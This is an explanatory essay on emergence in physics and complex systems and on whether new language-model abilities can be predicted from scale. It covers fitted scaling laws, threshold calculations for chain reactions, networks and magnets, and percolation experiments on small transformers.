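# Emergence in complex systems and the prediction of new AI capabilities from scale

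## What emergence means, and what scale means for a language model

Emergence occurs when a system has properties or regularities that its individual parts lack. A single water molecule is not wet, and a single gold atom does not shine. *On emergence from the perspective of symmetry-breaking in physical science* (Moon and LaRock, 2017) traces the idea in philosophy from John Stuart Mill in 1843 to C. D. Broad in 1925. It returned to physics in the 1970s. Since 2022, artificial intelligence researchers have used the word more narrowly, calling an ability emergent when smaller language models lack it and larger ones have it. This usage spread with a catalogue of such abilities by Wei and colleagues.

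Language models are programs that learn to predict text, and their scale is the size of the training run that produced them. Their average error at predicting text falls so regularly with scale that developers can estimate it before they train a large model. But people mostly want to know whether the next model will write a working program or find a security flaw in a bank's software, and whether anyone can predict this beforehand. That question is hard partly because "emergence" has several meanings, some of which rule out prediction by definition, while others have nothing to do with it.

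### Anderson's "More Is Different"

The modern discussion of emergence starts from Philip Anderson's short physics essay *More Is Different* (1972). Anderson was a reductionist who took it for granted that all ordinary matter obeys the same few laws of electrodynamics and quantum theory. But he rejected an assumption that many of his colleagues made without noticing, that someone who knows the basic laws could rebuild everything else from them. He called this the constructionist hypothesis and thought it broke down under "the twin difficulties of scale and complexity".

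His main example is the ammonia molecule, which has one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens. Chemists draw it as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the tip. The nitrogen is negatively charged and the hydrogens positively charged, so the molecule should have an electric dipole moment, meaning a negative end and a positive end. But as a student, Anderson was also learning that no stationary state of any system (a state that stays the same over time) has a dipole moment. The basic laws are the same for a pyramid and its mirror image, and in quantum mechanics a system can pass from one to the other unless some symmetry forbids it. Only an equal mixture of the two can therefore be stationary, and in that mixture the dipoles cancel. Ammonia is consistent with this rule because its nitrogen tunnels through the triangle of hydrogens, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second.

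Anderson then considers heavier molecules. Hydrogen phosphide, twice the weight of ammonia, inverts at a tenth of the frequency. Theory implies that phosphorus trifluoride also inverts, but nobody has seen it do so at a measurable rate. Sugar, with about 40 atoms, does not invert at all in practice, and every sugar molecule that a living organism makes has the same handedness. The same laws govern all these molecules, but a chemist has to treat ammonia as a mixture of two forms to account for its inversion, while treating sugar as a mixture of left- and right-handed forms is no help. Physicists call the sugar's condition broken symmetry, meaning that the state of the system has less symmetry than the laws that govern it. Moon and LaRock give a simpler example, the magnet. The equations favour no direction, yet below a certain temperature all the small magnets in a piece of iron line up in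 the same direction.

Strictly, such a change is sharp only in a system of infinitely many parts, and real systems approximate that sharpness. Anderson concluded that deriving the behaviour from the laws governing the parts would require solving a problem with infinitely many bodies and then applying the answer to a finite system. In practice, physicists saw the shape or pattern first and then found that the laws allowed it. Even after they had every law they needed, they took 30 years to explain superconductivity, the loss of electrical resistance in some cold metals.

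Anderson expected synthesis to be "all but impossible", which is a judgement about difficulty, though his essay is sometimes read as a proof that higher levels are unpredictable. He notes that scientists had worked out the regularity of crystals by the mid-nineteenth century without complicated reasoning. Even in his own field, then, some emergent properties were easy to anticipate and others very hard, and the essay offers no rule for telling them apart in advance. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, later took the essay as his model for thinking about larger AI systems.

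### Weak and strong emergence

Philosophers distinguish between the claim that a property is hard to derive from the parts and the claim that it does not follow from them at all. Anderson's readers can easily confuse the two.

*Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) gives the standard account of the milder claim. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. Bedau illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. One five-cell starting pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off debris. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to let it run, and it settles down after 1,103 steps. John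 Conway, who invented the game, proved that its patterns can form a universal computer, so no procedure can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle.

Bedau's condition depends on which derivations exist, not on what anyone knows, so even a being with unlimited calculating speed would still have to simulate the system. But he allows another kind of knowledge that matters a great deal for forecasting. By watching many random starting patterns, one can measure how often they soon produce a glider, a small shape that travels across the grid, and write down that frequency as a law. The law holds for random patterns in general, though no one has derived it from the rule. Observing many cases can therefore give reliable predictions about a class of systems, even when simulation is the only way to work out how each one will develop.

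Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it do not follow, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. Connecting such a phenomenon with physics would require new fundamental laws. Chalmers thinks there is exactly one clear case, consciousness. Bedau finds the notion "uncomfortably like magic" and sees no science that uses it.

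Only weak emergence bears on what a language model will be able to do. Whatever one thinks about machine consciousness, tests measure a model's outputs, and those outputs follow from arithmetic. Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, points out that a trained network with fixed weights gives the same output for the same input. Chalmers lists neural networks among the systems whose high-level behaviour one could deduce from the low level. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also sets strong emergence aside as irrelevant to deep learning. If an ability were strongly emergent, studying the network and its training could not yield a forecast even in principle. Forecasting a weakly emergent ability is difficult in practice, because the surest way to work out what a model can do is to train it, and a forecast is meant to come before that expense.

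Chalmers and Bedau use "weak" slightly differently, however. Chalmers calls a phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the lower-level principles. He says that emergence in this sense is a psychological property, and it can vanish when people learn more. Bedau's weak emergence rests on a mathematical fact about derivations, which new knowledge cannot change. If a language-model ability surprised everyone in 2022 but researchers could forecast it two years later, it would no longer be weakly emergent in Chalmers's sense but might still be in Bedau's.

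### Novelty, suddenness, surprise and lack of design

In writing about AI, "emergence" usually suggests that an ability is new, that it appeared suddenly, that nobody foresaw it, and that nobody put it there. Physics and ordinary engineering have cases where only some of these are true.

*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a review by a physicist, defines emergence by novelty and treats every other feature as optional, including suddenness. When water boils, its density jumps, but McKenzie does not count steam as qualitatively different from the liquid, because one can vary pressure and temperature along a route from one to the other with no jump. Glasses and some magnetic materials, by contrast, acquire new properties smoothly as they cool. The steepness of a test-score curve is therefore poor evidence for or against a qualitative change.

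Unpredictability is harder to define because "predict" is ambiguous. The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025), in the online notebook *Emergent Properties*, notes that it can mean to foresee something that has not yet happened or to deduce something, perhaps long after everyone has seen it. He adds that nobody can establish that a property is unpredictable, only that people with present abilities have failed to predict it. He gives little weight to foresight as a test of emergence because scientists mostly invent a theory of the parts to explain a large-scale fact they already know. Whether the theory "predicted" the fact therefore depends on what they happened to notice first.

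That attitude is reasonable for a physicist studying gases, but not for a developer about to train a model, who needs foresight. Suppose a score jumps, and a researcher then shows that a suitable formula passes smoothly through all the points. The researcher has deduced the jump in Shalizi's sense, but may have been unable to predict it.

McKenzie reports that experimenters discovered most new states of matter, including superconductivity, before theorists had predicted them. Theorists did predict a few, including Bose–Einstein condensates in thin atomic gases (a state in which very cold atoms behave as one) and topological insulators, which conduct electricity only at their surface. In every successful case, they worked from a simplified model of the relevant behaviour rather than a full description of a particular material's atoms.

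A system's behavior can be emergent in the sense that its designers didn't specify it. Chalmers recalls the example of a shared computer whose operating system slows to a crawl at around 35 users. The number 35 appears nowhere in the design, though an engineer might have worked it out. A payroll program, by contrast, does what its author wrote. People design a neural network's structure and learning procedure, but its abilities come from training, so CSET concludes that all of them are emergent in this sense. This seems right, but it makes this sense of emergence useless for forecasting, since it covers both the abilities that appeared when expected and those that surprised everyone.

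### Emergence as a shorter description

The most thorough objection to how AI researchers use the term "emergence" comes from complexity science. In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that the AI literature has mostly lost the term's technical meaning. On their account, a system has emergent properties when a new and much shorter description becomes available that still predicts its behaviour without the underlying details. Their standard example is a fluid. Tracking it molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of every particle, while fluid dynamics needs only a few bulk quantities, such as pressure and total mass. They call the move from the long description to the short one coarse-graining.

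Philosophers had been moving toward a similar view. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that the need for simulation is not enough for emergence. She amends Bedau's definition to require that the large-scale states also be compressible, meaning that they can be described more briefly than by listing them in full.

Krakauer and colleagues say the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

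1. Scaling: adding more components of a generic kind produces a new internal organisation that has a shorter description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and the new organisation again has its own description.
3. Compression: the system itself forms compressed internal representations and uses them to work better.
4. Novel bases: it finds a small "alphabet" of elements from which it can encode the regularities it meets.
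5. Generalisation: abilities it acquired on one task serve it on different tasks.

Krakauer and colleagues also divide emergent systems by where the complexity comes from. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals and fluids, large numbers of simple and nearly identical parts produce complex structure from simple interactions. Quartz, for example, produces a voltage under pressure without any training of its atoms. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, much of the structure comes from a complex environment, and learning or evolution adjusts the parts one by one. A language model is trained on an enormous body of human writing, and if that writing contains a great deal of arithmetic, the model's ability to do arithmetic needs less explanation. Krakauer and colleagues accept that knowledge-in systems, such as flocks of birds, can show emergence, but they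 want evidence about the internal mechanism as well as the outward behaviour.

According to this analysis, a jump in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. A shorter description can become available without any abrupt change, and scores can jump for other reasons. For example, a computer program may do nothing useful until someone adds its final control loop. Its performance then leaps, but nothing has emerged. The analysis also cautions against a loose comparison with phase transitions. When water freezes, the control parameter is temperature, a single number, whereas the "scale" on the horizontal axis of an AI chart stands for billions of interdependent adjustable numbers, a vast body of text, or both.

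They find more promise in a case that did not involve scale. Researchers trained a small network only on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. The evidence is still incomplete, because later work suggested that the network had learned something closer to a large collection of rules of thumb than a model of the board.

Havlík takes the opposite view. The individual units of a network do simple sums, and no single unit or layer recognises a cat, yet the trained network does. He regards this as the same kind of emergence as in physics and biology, a capacity of the whole that nobody can infer from the parts. The example shows novelty in McKenzie's sense, but it does not show that the network has the compressed internal model that Krakauer and colleagues require. The two sides are therefore largely applying different tests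 to the same facts. Nobody can use the stricter test to judge most of the disputed abilities until someone has examined how the network works internally.

A forecaster can grant all of this and still reply that the jump matters. CSET points out that a model that can almost do a task is often hardly more useful than one that cannot do it at all, so the all-or-nothing score may be the one to watch. The unfinished program also supports the forecaster. If a model has every component of a cyberattack except one, and the next model has that one, the people attacked are harmed whether or not the change counts as emergence. The stricter definition doesn't supply a forecast either. Krakauer and colleagues say they do not know in advance which tasks a model will master just by growing and which require a qualitative change inside it. Their criticism does rule out one shortcut, which is to call a jump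 a phase transition and assume that the methods physicists use to locate phase transitions will apply.

### What a language model learns

A language model works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are adjustable numbers. There may be billions of them, and they start out random. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model works through a huge body of text. After each batch, an algorithm shifts the parameters slightly so that the tokens that did come next would have received higher probability. The model learns grammar and facts through these adjustments, without anyone entering them by hand.

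Pretraining loss, also called cross-entropy loss, measures how well a language model predicts the next token. It is the average of −log p over many tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The value of −log p is zero when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 13.5% (e^−2.0, the geometric mean of p).

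Scale has three components: the number of parameters (N), the number of tokens in the training data (D), and the computation used in training (C), which researchers count in elementary arithmetic operations. Each parameter takes part in about six operations for each training token, so C ≈ 6ND. A developer with a fixed amount of computation must therefore choose between training a larger model and training on more tokens.

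### The scaling law and a worked calculation

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, set out to find the best choice. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted the final losses with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Both terms shrink as scale grows, at rates set by their exponents. The five constants come from the fit rather than from first principles, so the formula is the same type of law as Bedau's glider frequency.

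The constants that Hoffmann and colleagues first published were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published chart and found that the original fit did not match them, partly because the fitting program had stopped too early. Their corrected version is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion training tokens, the parameter term is 482.01 divided by 7 billion to the power 0.3478 (about 2,655), which is 0.182. The data term, calculated the same way, is 0.175. Adding both terms to the floor of 1.817 gives a loss of 2.17. The table repeats the calculation for models with ten and a hundred times as many parameters and tokens.

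| Parameters | Tokens | Computation (operations) | Parameter term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ | 0.182 | 0.175 | 2.17 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

Each row uses a hundred times as much computation as the one above it. The typical probability that the model gives the right token rises from 11% to 14% and then to 15%, and the constant E implies a ceiling of 16%.

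All three rows use 20 tokens per parameter because the formula puts the best ratio close to that. Substituting D = C/(6N) and minimizing the loss over N at fixed C gives the point where α times the parameter term equals β times the data term. In the first row these products are 0.063 and 0.064, so the split is very close to optimal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the same derivation and adds that the best ratio hardly changes with the budget, because α and β are nearly equal.

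Such an extrapolation is sensitive to the fitted constants. The original constants, put into the same formula, give losses of 2.15, 1.92 and 1.81 for the three rows. The two versions differ by 0.02 in the first row and by 0.08 in the last, which is nearly the whole improvement predicted from the last hundredfold increase in computation. Two fits to much the same experiments can thus agree well within the range of the data and diverge beyond it. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) finds that how well the formula extrapolates also depends on how wide a range of token-to-parameter ratios the training runs covered.

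The form of the equation is a convenient choice. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) refits the reconstructed data and gets almost the same constants as Besiroglu and colleagues, but shows that more flexible statistical methods fit the points better. The constants also depend on the kind of text. For computer code, *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) obtains a floor of only 0.22 from 117 training runs, as might be expected because code is far more regular. A rival formula with no floor fits those runs slightly better, with an average error of 0.82% against 1.03%. E is therefore best treated as a fitted number, and the 16% ceiling is not a known limit on prediction. Still, errors of about 1% within the range of the experiments are small, and few quantities in AI are as easy to predict.

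Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusion by training Chinchilla with the same computing budget as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. The corrected formula gives a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.00 for Gopher. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. The formula ranks the two models correctly, but it gives no way to convert a 0.03 difference in loss into a difference in exam scores.

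## How thresholds arise and when they can be calculated in advance

A scaling law predicts a quantity that changes smoothly, but predicting when a model will first do something new requires locating a threshold. Researchers in other sciences can sometimes calculate a threshold before running an experiment. A short calculation gives the critical point for a chain reaction, a random network and a simple model of a magnet.

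### Chain reactions and epidemics

In a branching process, each event causes on average k further events of the same kind, as when neutrons split atoms in a reactor or people pass on an infection. If the process starts from one event, the expected number in generation n is k^n. After 500 generations, that number is about 0.007 if k = 0.99 and about 145 if k = 1.01. The expected total over all generations is 100 if k = 0.99, but if k = 1.01 it reaches about 14,500 by generation 500 and keeps growing.

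These are averages, and single chains vary widely. If the number of further events follows a Poisson distribution (usual for counts of independent rare events), only about 2% of chains with k = 1.01 go on forever, and most of the rest die out early. Passing the threshold makes a large outbreak possible, but any particular case may not start one.

Health authorities can use the threshold before an outbreak begins. If each infected person would infect three others in a population without immunity, immunising a share v of the population lowers k to 3(1 − v), which falls below 1 when v exceeds two thirds. In a lump of fissile metal, k depends on size, because neutrons escape through the surface and a larger lump has less surface for its volume. Adding more of the same material is therefore enough to push k above 1.

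### Random networks

Take a very large number of points and link pairs of them at random until each point has c links on average. Let S be the share of points in the largest connected cluster. A point lies outside that cluster if none of its links leads into it. On average cS of its links do, so the Poisson distribution gives a probability of e^(−cS) that none does. That probability must equal 1 − S, which means that

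S = 1 − e^(−cS)

S = 0 always solves this equation. The right-hand side starts at zero with slope c and then bends downwards, so it can equal S a second time only if c is greater than 1. For c = 0.9 the only solution is S = 0, so each cluster holds a negligible share of the points. For c = 1.1, 1.5 and 2 the nonzero solutions are 0.18, 0.58 and 0.80. One can find them by putting a guess into the right-hand side, then putting the result back in, and so on. With c = 1.5, a first guess of 1 gives 0.78, then 0.69, then 0.64, and the numbers settle at 0.58.

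The same equation, with k in place of c, gives the share of branching chains that never die out. This is because following links outwards from a point also forms a branching chain, in which each newly reached point leads on average to c more.

### The magnet

Each atom in a piece of iron acts as a small magnet, and in the simplest model it points either up or down. Neighbouring atoms tend to align, while heat disturbs them. Mean-field theory simplifies the problem by letting each atom respond to the average of all the others. Let m be that average, from −1 (all down) to 1 (all up), let J be the strength of the pull towards alignment, and let T be the temperature in the same units. Then

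m = tanh(Jm/T)

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that passes through zero with slope 1 and levels off at −1 and 1. When T is above J, the only solution is m = 0. When T is below J, m = 0 is still a solution, but it is unstable because a slight excess of atoms pointing up makes more of them point up. There are also two stable solutions, one on each side of zero. They are m = ±0.53 at T = 0.9J and m = ±0.96 at T = 0.5J.

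The equation gives the temperature below which the magnet must settle in one direction, but not which direction. A chance fluctuation or a weak stray field determines that, and the result is broken symmetry, as in Anderson's molecules. Even a complete calculation of a threshold can therefore fail to predict some of what happens beyond it.

Mean-field theory can also put the threshold in the wrong place. It gives a critical temperature 76% higher than Lars Onsager's exact 1944 solution for atoms on a square grid that pull only on their four nearest neighbours. For atoms in a single line, it predicts a transition that doesn't exist. McKenzie distinguishes toy models, which may reveal the minimum that a phenomenon requires, from effective theories, which represent a system more accurately. A forecaster can use a toy model to show that a threshold is possible, but the number it gives may be far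 from the true value.

### Jumps, sharp onsets and steep curves

Physicists distinguish true jumps, also called first-order transitions, from continuous transitions. In a true jump, the order parameter skips from one value to another. The magnet does this at T = 0.5J if most of its atoms start out pointing up and a downward field slowly grows. The magnetisation falls gradually from 0.96 to 0.71, then flips to −0.99 when the field reaches about 0.27J. Removing the field does not flip the magnetisation back, so the state depends on the system's history as well as its present conditions.

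In a continuous transition, the order parameter grows from zero without a jump, starting at a definite point. The giant cluster and the cooling magnet both behave this way, but the magnetisation rises much faster. It reaches 17% of its maximum when T is 1% below its critical value, while the cluster holds about 2% of the points when c is 1% above its critical value.

A curve can also be steep without any critical point. Suppose a frost of −5°C kills almost none of the plants in a field and one of −6°C kills nearly all, because the plants have similar tolerances. Each plant lives or dies independently, and a field a thousand times larger would give the same curve.

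Comparing systems of different sizes helps tell these cases apart, because a real transition sharpens as the system grows and the frost curve does not. At exactly c = 1, the largest cluster in a network of a thousand points typically has on the order of 100 of them, or 10%. In a network of a million points it has on the order of 10,000, or 1%. The share is exactly zero only in an infinite network. Any single finite system shows a rounded rise, which might be a blurred jump, a blurred onset or just a steep curve. Widely spaced measurements make these harder to distinguish. Someone who measured a network only at c = 0.5 and c = 5 would find shares of 0 and 0.99 and might well report a jump. A chart of an AI ability has the same weakness if it covers only a few model sizes, each several times larger than the last.

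Some emergent properties have no threshold. Division of labour is emergent in the sense of novelty, because it belongs to an economy and not to any single person in it. In a hamlet, the same household farms, bakes and mends its own tools, while a large city can support someone who repairs only violin bows. Each trade may need some minimum number of customers, but the minimums differ so much between trades that the number of trades rises gradually with population, and there is no particular population at which specialisation begins.

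### What made the calculations possible

In all three examples, researchers knew a rule for the parts, had found the right control parameter and had defined an order parameter.

| System | Rule for the parts | Control parameter | Critical value | Order parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branching process | Each event causes k more on average | k | 1 | Chance that a chain never dies out |
| Random network | Links join random pairs of points | Links per point, c | 1 | Share of points in the largest cluster, S |
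| Mean-field magnet | Each atom tends to align with the average | T/J | 1 | Average alignment, m |

The choice of control parameter matters because the number of links alone does not determine whether a network has a giant cluster. A network with a million links has c = 2 if it has a million points and c = 0.2 if it has ten million.

Knowing all of a system's rules doesn't guarantee that its threshold can be found quickly. In 2019 Eric De Giuli introduced the Random Language Model, a fully specified collection of grammars with random weights. Its output goes from gibberish to structured text as a "temperature" changes. Yet *Phase structure of the Random Language Model* (Giorlandino, De Giuli and Goldt, 2026) reports that the location and nature of this change had remained unclear.

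### Warning signs when the rule is unknown

A lake's behaviour may give a warning before the water suddenly turns murky, even though nobody has an equation for the lake. Systems close to many kinds of threshold recover more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. In the branching process, if 100 extra infections arrive, the expected number of cases descended from them takes seven generations to fall below one when k = 0.5, and about 460 when k = 0.99. Disturbances that fade slowly also accumulate. If random shocks of constant size keep arriving and a fraction k of each deviation carries over to the next step, the variance of the fluctuations is 1/(1 − k²) times that of the shocks, a factor of 1.3 at k = 0.5 and 50 at k = 0.99. An observer who sees fluctuations grow and successive measurements become more alike can therefore infer that k is approaching 1 without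 knowing what determines k.

Marten Scheffer and colleagues brought this idea to wide attention in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), a review that covered ecosystems, the climate and financial markets. Other researchers have since looked for the signals before epileptic seizures and episodes of depression.

Early warning signals give false alarms. Kéfi and colleagues (2013) showed that they also precede transitions that are not catastrophic, so forecasters cannot tell from a signal whether a jump or a mild change is coming. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, pointed to a bias in the usual test of these signals, which uses historical records of systems known to have collapsed. Some of those systems collapsed by chance without approaching a threshold, and the chance excursion that carried them over can look like a warning.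 Such tests measure how often a signal precedes a known collapse, but a forecaster needs to know how often a collapse follows a signal.

Early warning signals also miss real transitions. A large enough shock can push a system into another state while it is still far from its threshold. Boerlijst and colleagues (2013) described ecological models that collapse without early warning, and O'Brien and colleagues (2023) found that the signals had limited applicability to data from real lakes. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) studies a slow system that drives a faster one. When the slow system tips, it can push the fast one over its own threshold. The warning time for the fast system is then typically limited to about the time the slow system takes to tip, even if the original pressure built up over a much longer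 period.

The method is hard to apply to a series of language models because it requires many observations of one system as it is disturbed and recovers, and a developer typically has only a few finished models of different sizes. A single training run comes closer to meeting this requirement, since researchers can save and test the model thousands of times during the run.

### Percolation in an artificial language

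The most direct attempt to apply a threshold calculation to neural networks uses the random network. In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on an artificial language for which they had written all the rules. A grammar determined the order of the parts of speech, and rules called type constraints determined which words could go together, so that a man could walk but a telephone could not. The language had 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided equally into ten classes, and each entity was linked to a random 15% of the properties in its class. The model learned to write sentences, unscramble shuffled ones and build sentences around given words. It trained on newly generated sentences throughout, so it could not improve by memorising a fixed set.

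The model learned in stages. It produced grammatical sentences after about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps it rapidly learned which subjects, verbs and objects fit together, going from almost no correct cases to nearly all, and soon afterwards it improved at unscrambling. Its score for knowing which descriptions fit which entities stayed only slightly above 10%, the level expected from guessing among ten classes. After about 10,000 steps this score rose too, reaching 30–35%. Memorising the training pairs could have produced 15% on average and 20% at best, so the model had begun to generalise to pairs it had never seen.

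Lubana and colleagues explain this last stage with a network that links each entity to the properties it is paired with in the training text. If the text includes a walking man, a stoic man and a walking lawyer, a path runs from the lawyer through walking and the man to stoicism, so a learner could infer that a lawyer can be stoic. No path connects the lawyer to ringing, because ringing is linked only to telephones. With few links, the network consists of small fragments. When the number of links passes roughly the square root of entities times properties, a giant cluster forms, and the learner can connect most pairs in it. The predicted training time for the change is therefore proportional to that square root, so quadrupling the number of properties should double the time.

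To check this, Lubana and colleagues took runs with different numbers of properties and replotted them with the training steps divided by the square root of that number. The points where the descriptive scores began to climb lined up, as the theory predicted. This is a real success, but a limited one, because the researchers applied the formula to runs they had already made and tested only how the threshold changes with the number of properties, not its actual value. For their main language, the formula puts the threshold at the square root of the 16 million possible pairs, or about 4,000 pairs. The training text had almost certainly contained far more pairs than that by the time the scores rose, which suggests that one occurrence of a pair is not enough to create a usable link in the model.

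The theory also failed on a task that depends on the same knowledge. The point at which the model began to unscramble descriptive sentences scaled with the number of properties to the power 1.5, so quadrupling the properties made it come eight times later. When Lubana and colleagues doubled the number of entities to 1,800, that exponent rose to nearly 2, while the exponent for the descriptive check stayed at 0.5. They had no explanation. Percolation theory thus predicted how the point at which the model starts learning a shared regularity would shift, but not when the model could use it in a particular task, which is usually what people want to know.

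Their definition of emergence also fits poorly with their percolation model. It requires that performance improve suddenly, that several tasks improve together, and that the model being trained learn some regularity in the data at the same point. The 2024 version required "nonlinear" improvement, and the version published in 2025 changed this to "discontinuous". But percolation is a continuous transition, in which the giant cluster grows from nothing without a jump.

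### Later experiments

*ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a study by an overlapping group, found a similar pattern in a real language model, Llama-3.1-8B, without further training. The researchers placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" on a grid, moved at random between neighbouring squares and gave the model the resulting list of words. As the list grew, the model's predictions of valid next words improved slowly and then, past a certain length, much faster. Shortly before this speed-up, its internal representations of the words had come to match the layout of the grid. The turning point moved in a regular way with the size of the grid, as a percolation threshold might. But Park and colleagues call the analogy "still loose", because their grids were small and a proper test would need sizes at least a hundred times apart. Here too,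 the control parameter was the length of the input, and the model's scale stayed fixed.

Ma (2026), in *Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States*, distinguishes what the data make possible from what the model learns. A small transformer received strings of 11 binary digits and had to output, after each digit, whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. Ma treated each training example as a link between the first five digits and the last six. Once the links connect everything, the examples determine how all the parts of the rule fit together. Starting from 64 examples, adding about 205 new ones was enough for the links to connect everything in half of 10,000 random trials.

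The model improved only some time after the data were sufficient. Ma gave some trained copies of the model 1,216 new examples, which fully connected the network of data, and gave other copies the same number of repeated examples. Differences inside the models appeared within 5 training updates, but the copies with new data became measurably more accurate only after 400 updates. Learning could also reverse. In 24 of 30 runs on a fixed and fully connected set of examples, accuracy rose above 80% and later fell below 50%, and in 20 of those it recovered before the run ended. A model therefore needs a connected network of data to infer the whole rule from the examples, but that connection doesn't determine when the model learns the rule or ensure that it retains it.

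*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) looks for a transition without a theory of where it should occur. Hong and Hong trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict the letters of Shakespeare's plays, using five seeds. Between the 230th and 250th passes through the training data, the average length of the correct words it wrote rose from about 1.5 letters to 2.5. The variety of its misspellings peaked and then collapsed. The loss curve showed nothing unusual. Hong and Hong take the timing of these changes as evidence of a phase transition and suggest that similar statistics might be used to anticipate new abilities in larger models.

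The change in the model's writing looks real, but the evidence for a phase transition is weak. Hong and Hong mainly relied on dividing the text into windows of 21 words, counting the correct words in each and comparing the variance of the counts with their mean. The ratio fell from near 1 to well below it for correct words and moved the opposite way for incorrect ones, which they interpret as hidden order replacing randomness. But if every word were correct independently with probability p, the ratio would be 1 − p for correct words and p for incorrect ones, so getting more words right would produce the same reversal. Hong and Hong also used only one model size and list a test across sizes as future work, so they cannot distinguish a transition from a steep curve. Their control parameter was training time, so the study doesn't directly show what a larger model would do.

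### What language models lack

In one sense, developers know the rule for the parts of a language model exactly, because they wrote the arithmetic and the training procedure. This is much less useful than the rule for a magnet, where the atoms are all alike and one average can stand for the rest, because the parts of a trained network are not uniform in that way. Lubana and colleagues could calculate how a threshold would move because they knew which facts in their language supported which others. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, states the general idea that a capability appears when the graph of learned regularities percolates, but nobody has that graph for ordinary human writing.

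Scale is probably not the right control parameter for every ability. In the cases researchers can solve, the threshold depends on a ratio. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a simplified model that learns from examples in its input. Whether it memorises its training tasks or generalises to new ones depends on how many different tasks it saw relative to the number of dimensions in the problem. In real pretraining, *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that model size did not affect when models developed induction heads, which are components that help them continue repeated patterns. A chart plotted against model size would not reveal this kind of threshold.

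An order parameter is easier to find for some abilities than for others. Lubana and colleagues could check every sentence against a grammar they had written. For an ability such as finding security flaws, developers have a test score, but they don't know which underlying regularity, if any, it tracks. Loss is easy to measure, but it is an average over all text, so a change that matters for one ability may barely affect it.

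## Steinhardt's argument that more scale brings new properties

Nobody can yet calculate where a language model's thresholds are, but we may be able to tell from the history of machine learning (ML) whether to expect any. In *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, Steinhardt (2022) argued from that history that larger systems would keep acquiring abilities nobody had designed. Later that year, Wei and colleagues adapted his definition of emergence for their catalogue.

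Steinhardt defines emergence as a qualitative change that arises from a quantitative increase in scale. If the change is sharp, as in a nuclear chain reaction, he also calls it a phase transition. He also counts gradual changes as emergence, such as the spread of specialised trades as a population grows. His definition requires neither surprise nor the shorter description that Krakauer and colleagues look for. But in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), he calls emergent properties "by nature discontinuous", which would rule out gradual changes like specialisation.

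The argument has five steps:

1. Increases in scale have repeatedly brought qualitative changes in machine learning.
2. Such changes are common in other sciences, so the cases in machine learning are probably not a coincidence.
3. Scale will go on increasing.
4. Machine learning will therefore probably see more qualitative changes.
5. A qualitative change does not continue an earlier trend, so anyone who only extends trends will miss some of these changes.

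### Four cases from machine learning

Steinhardt's earliest example is the rise of machine learning, which he attributes to cheap storage. Warren Weaver suggested using statistics for translation in 1949, but IBM did not publish its first statistical translation model until 1988. A gigabyte of storage cost over $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, in 2021 dollars. IBM's training text contained 2.87 million sentences of parliamentary proceedings, which would have been hard to handle before the price fell.

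Growth in computing power then had a similar effect on neural networks. Deep networks usually perform worse than simpler methods when data and computation are scarce, but much better when both are plentiful. As hardware improved, translation researchers replaced systems that used hand-coded features with neural networks, and later simply adapted general language models.

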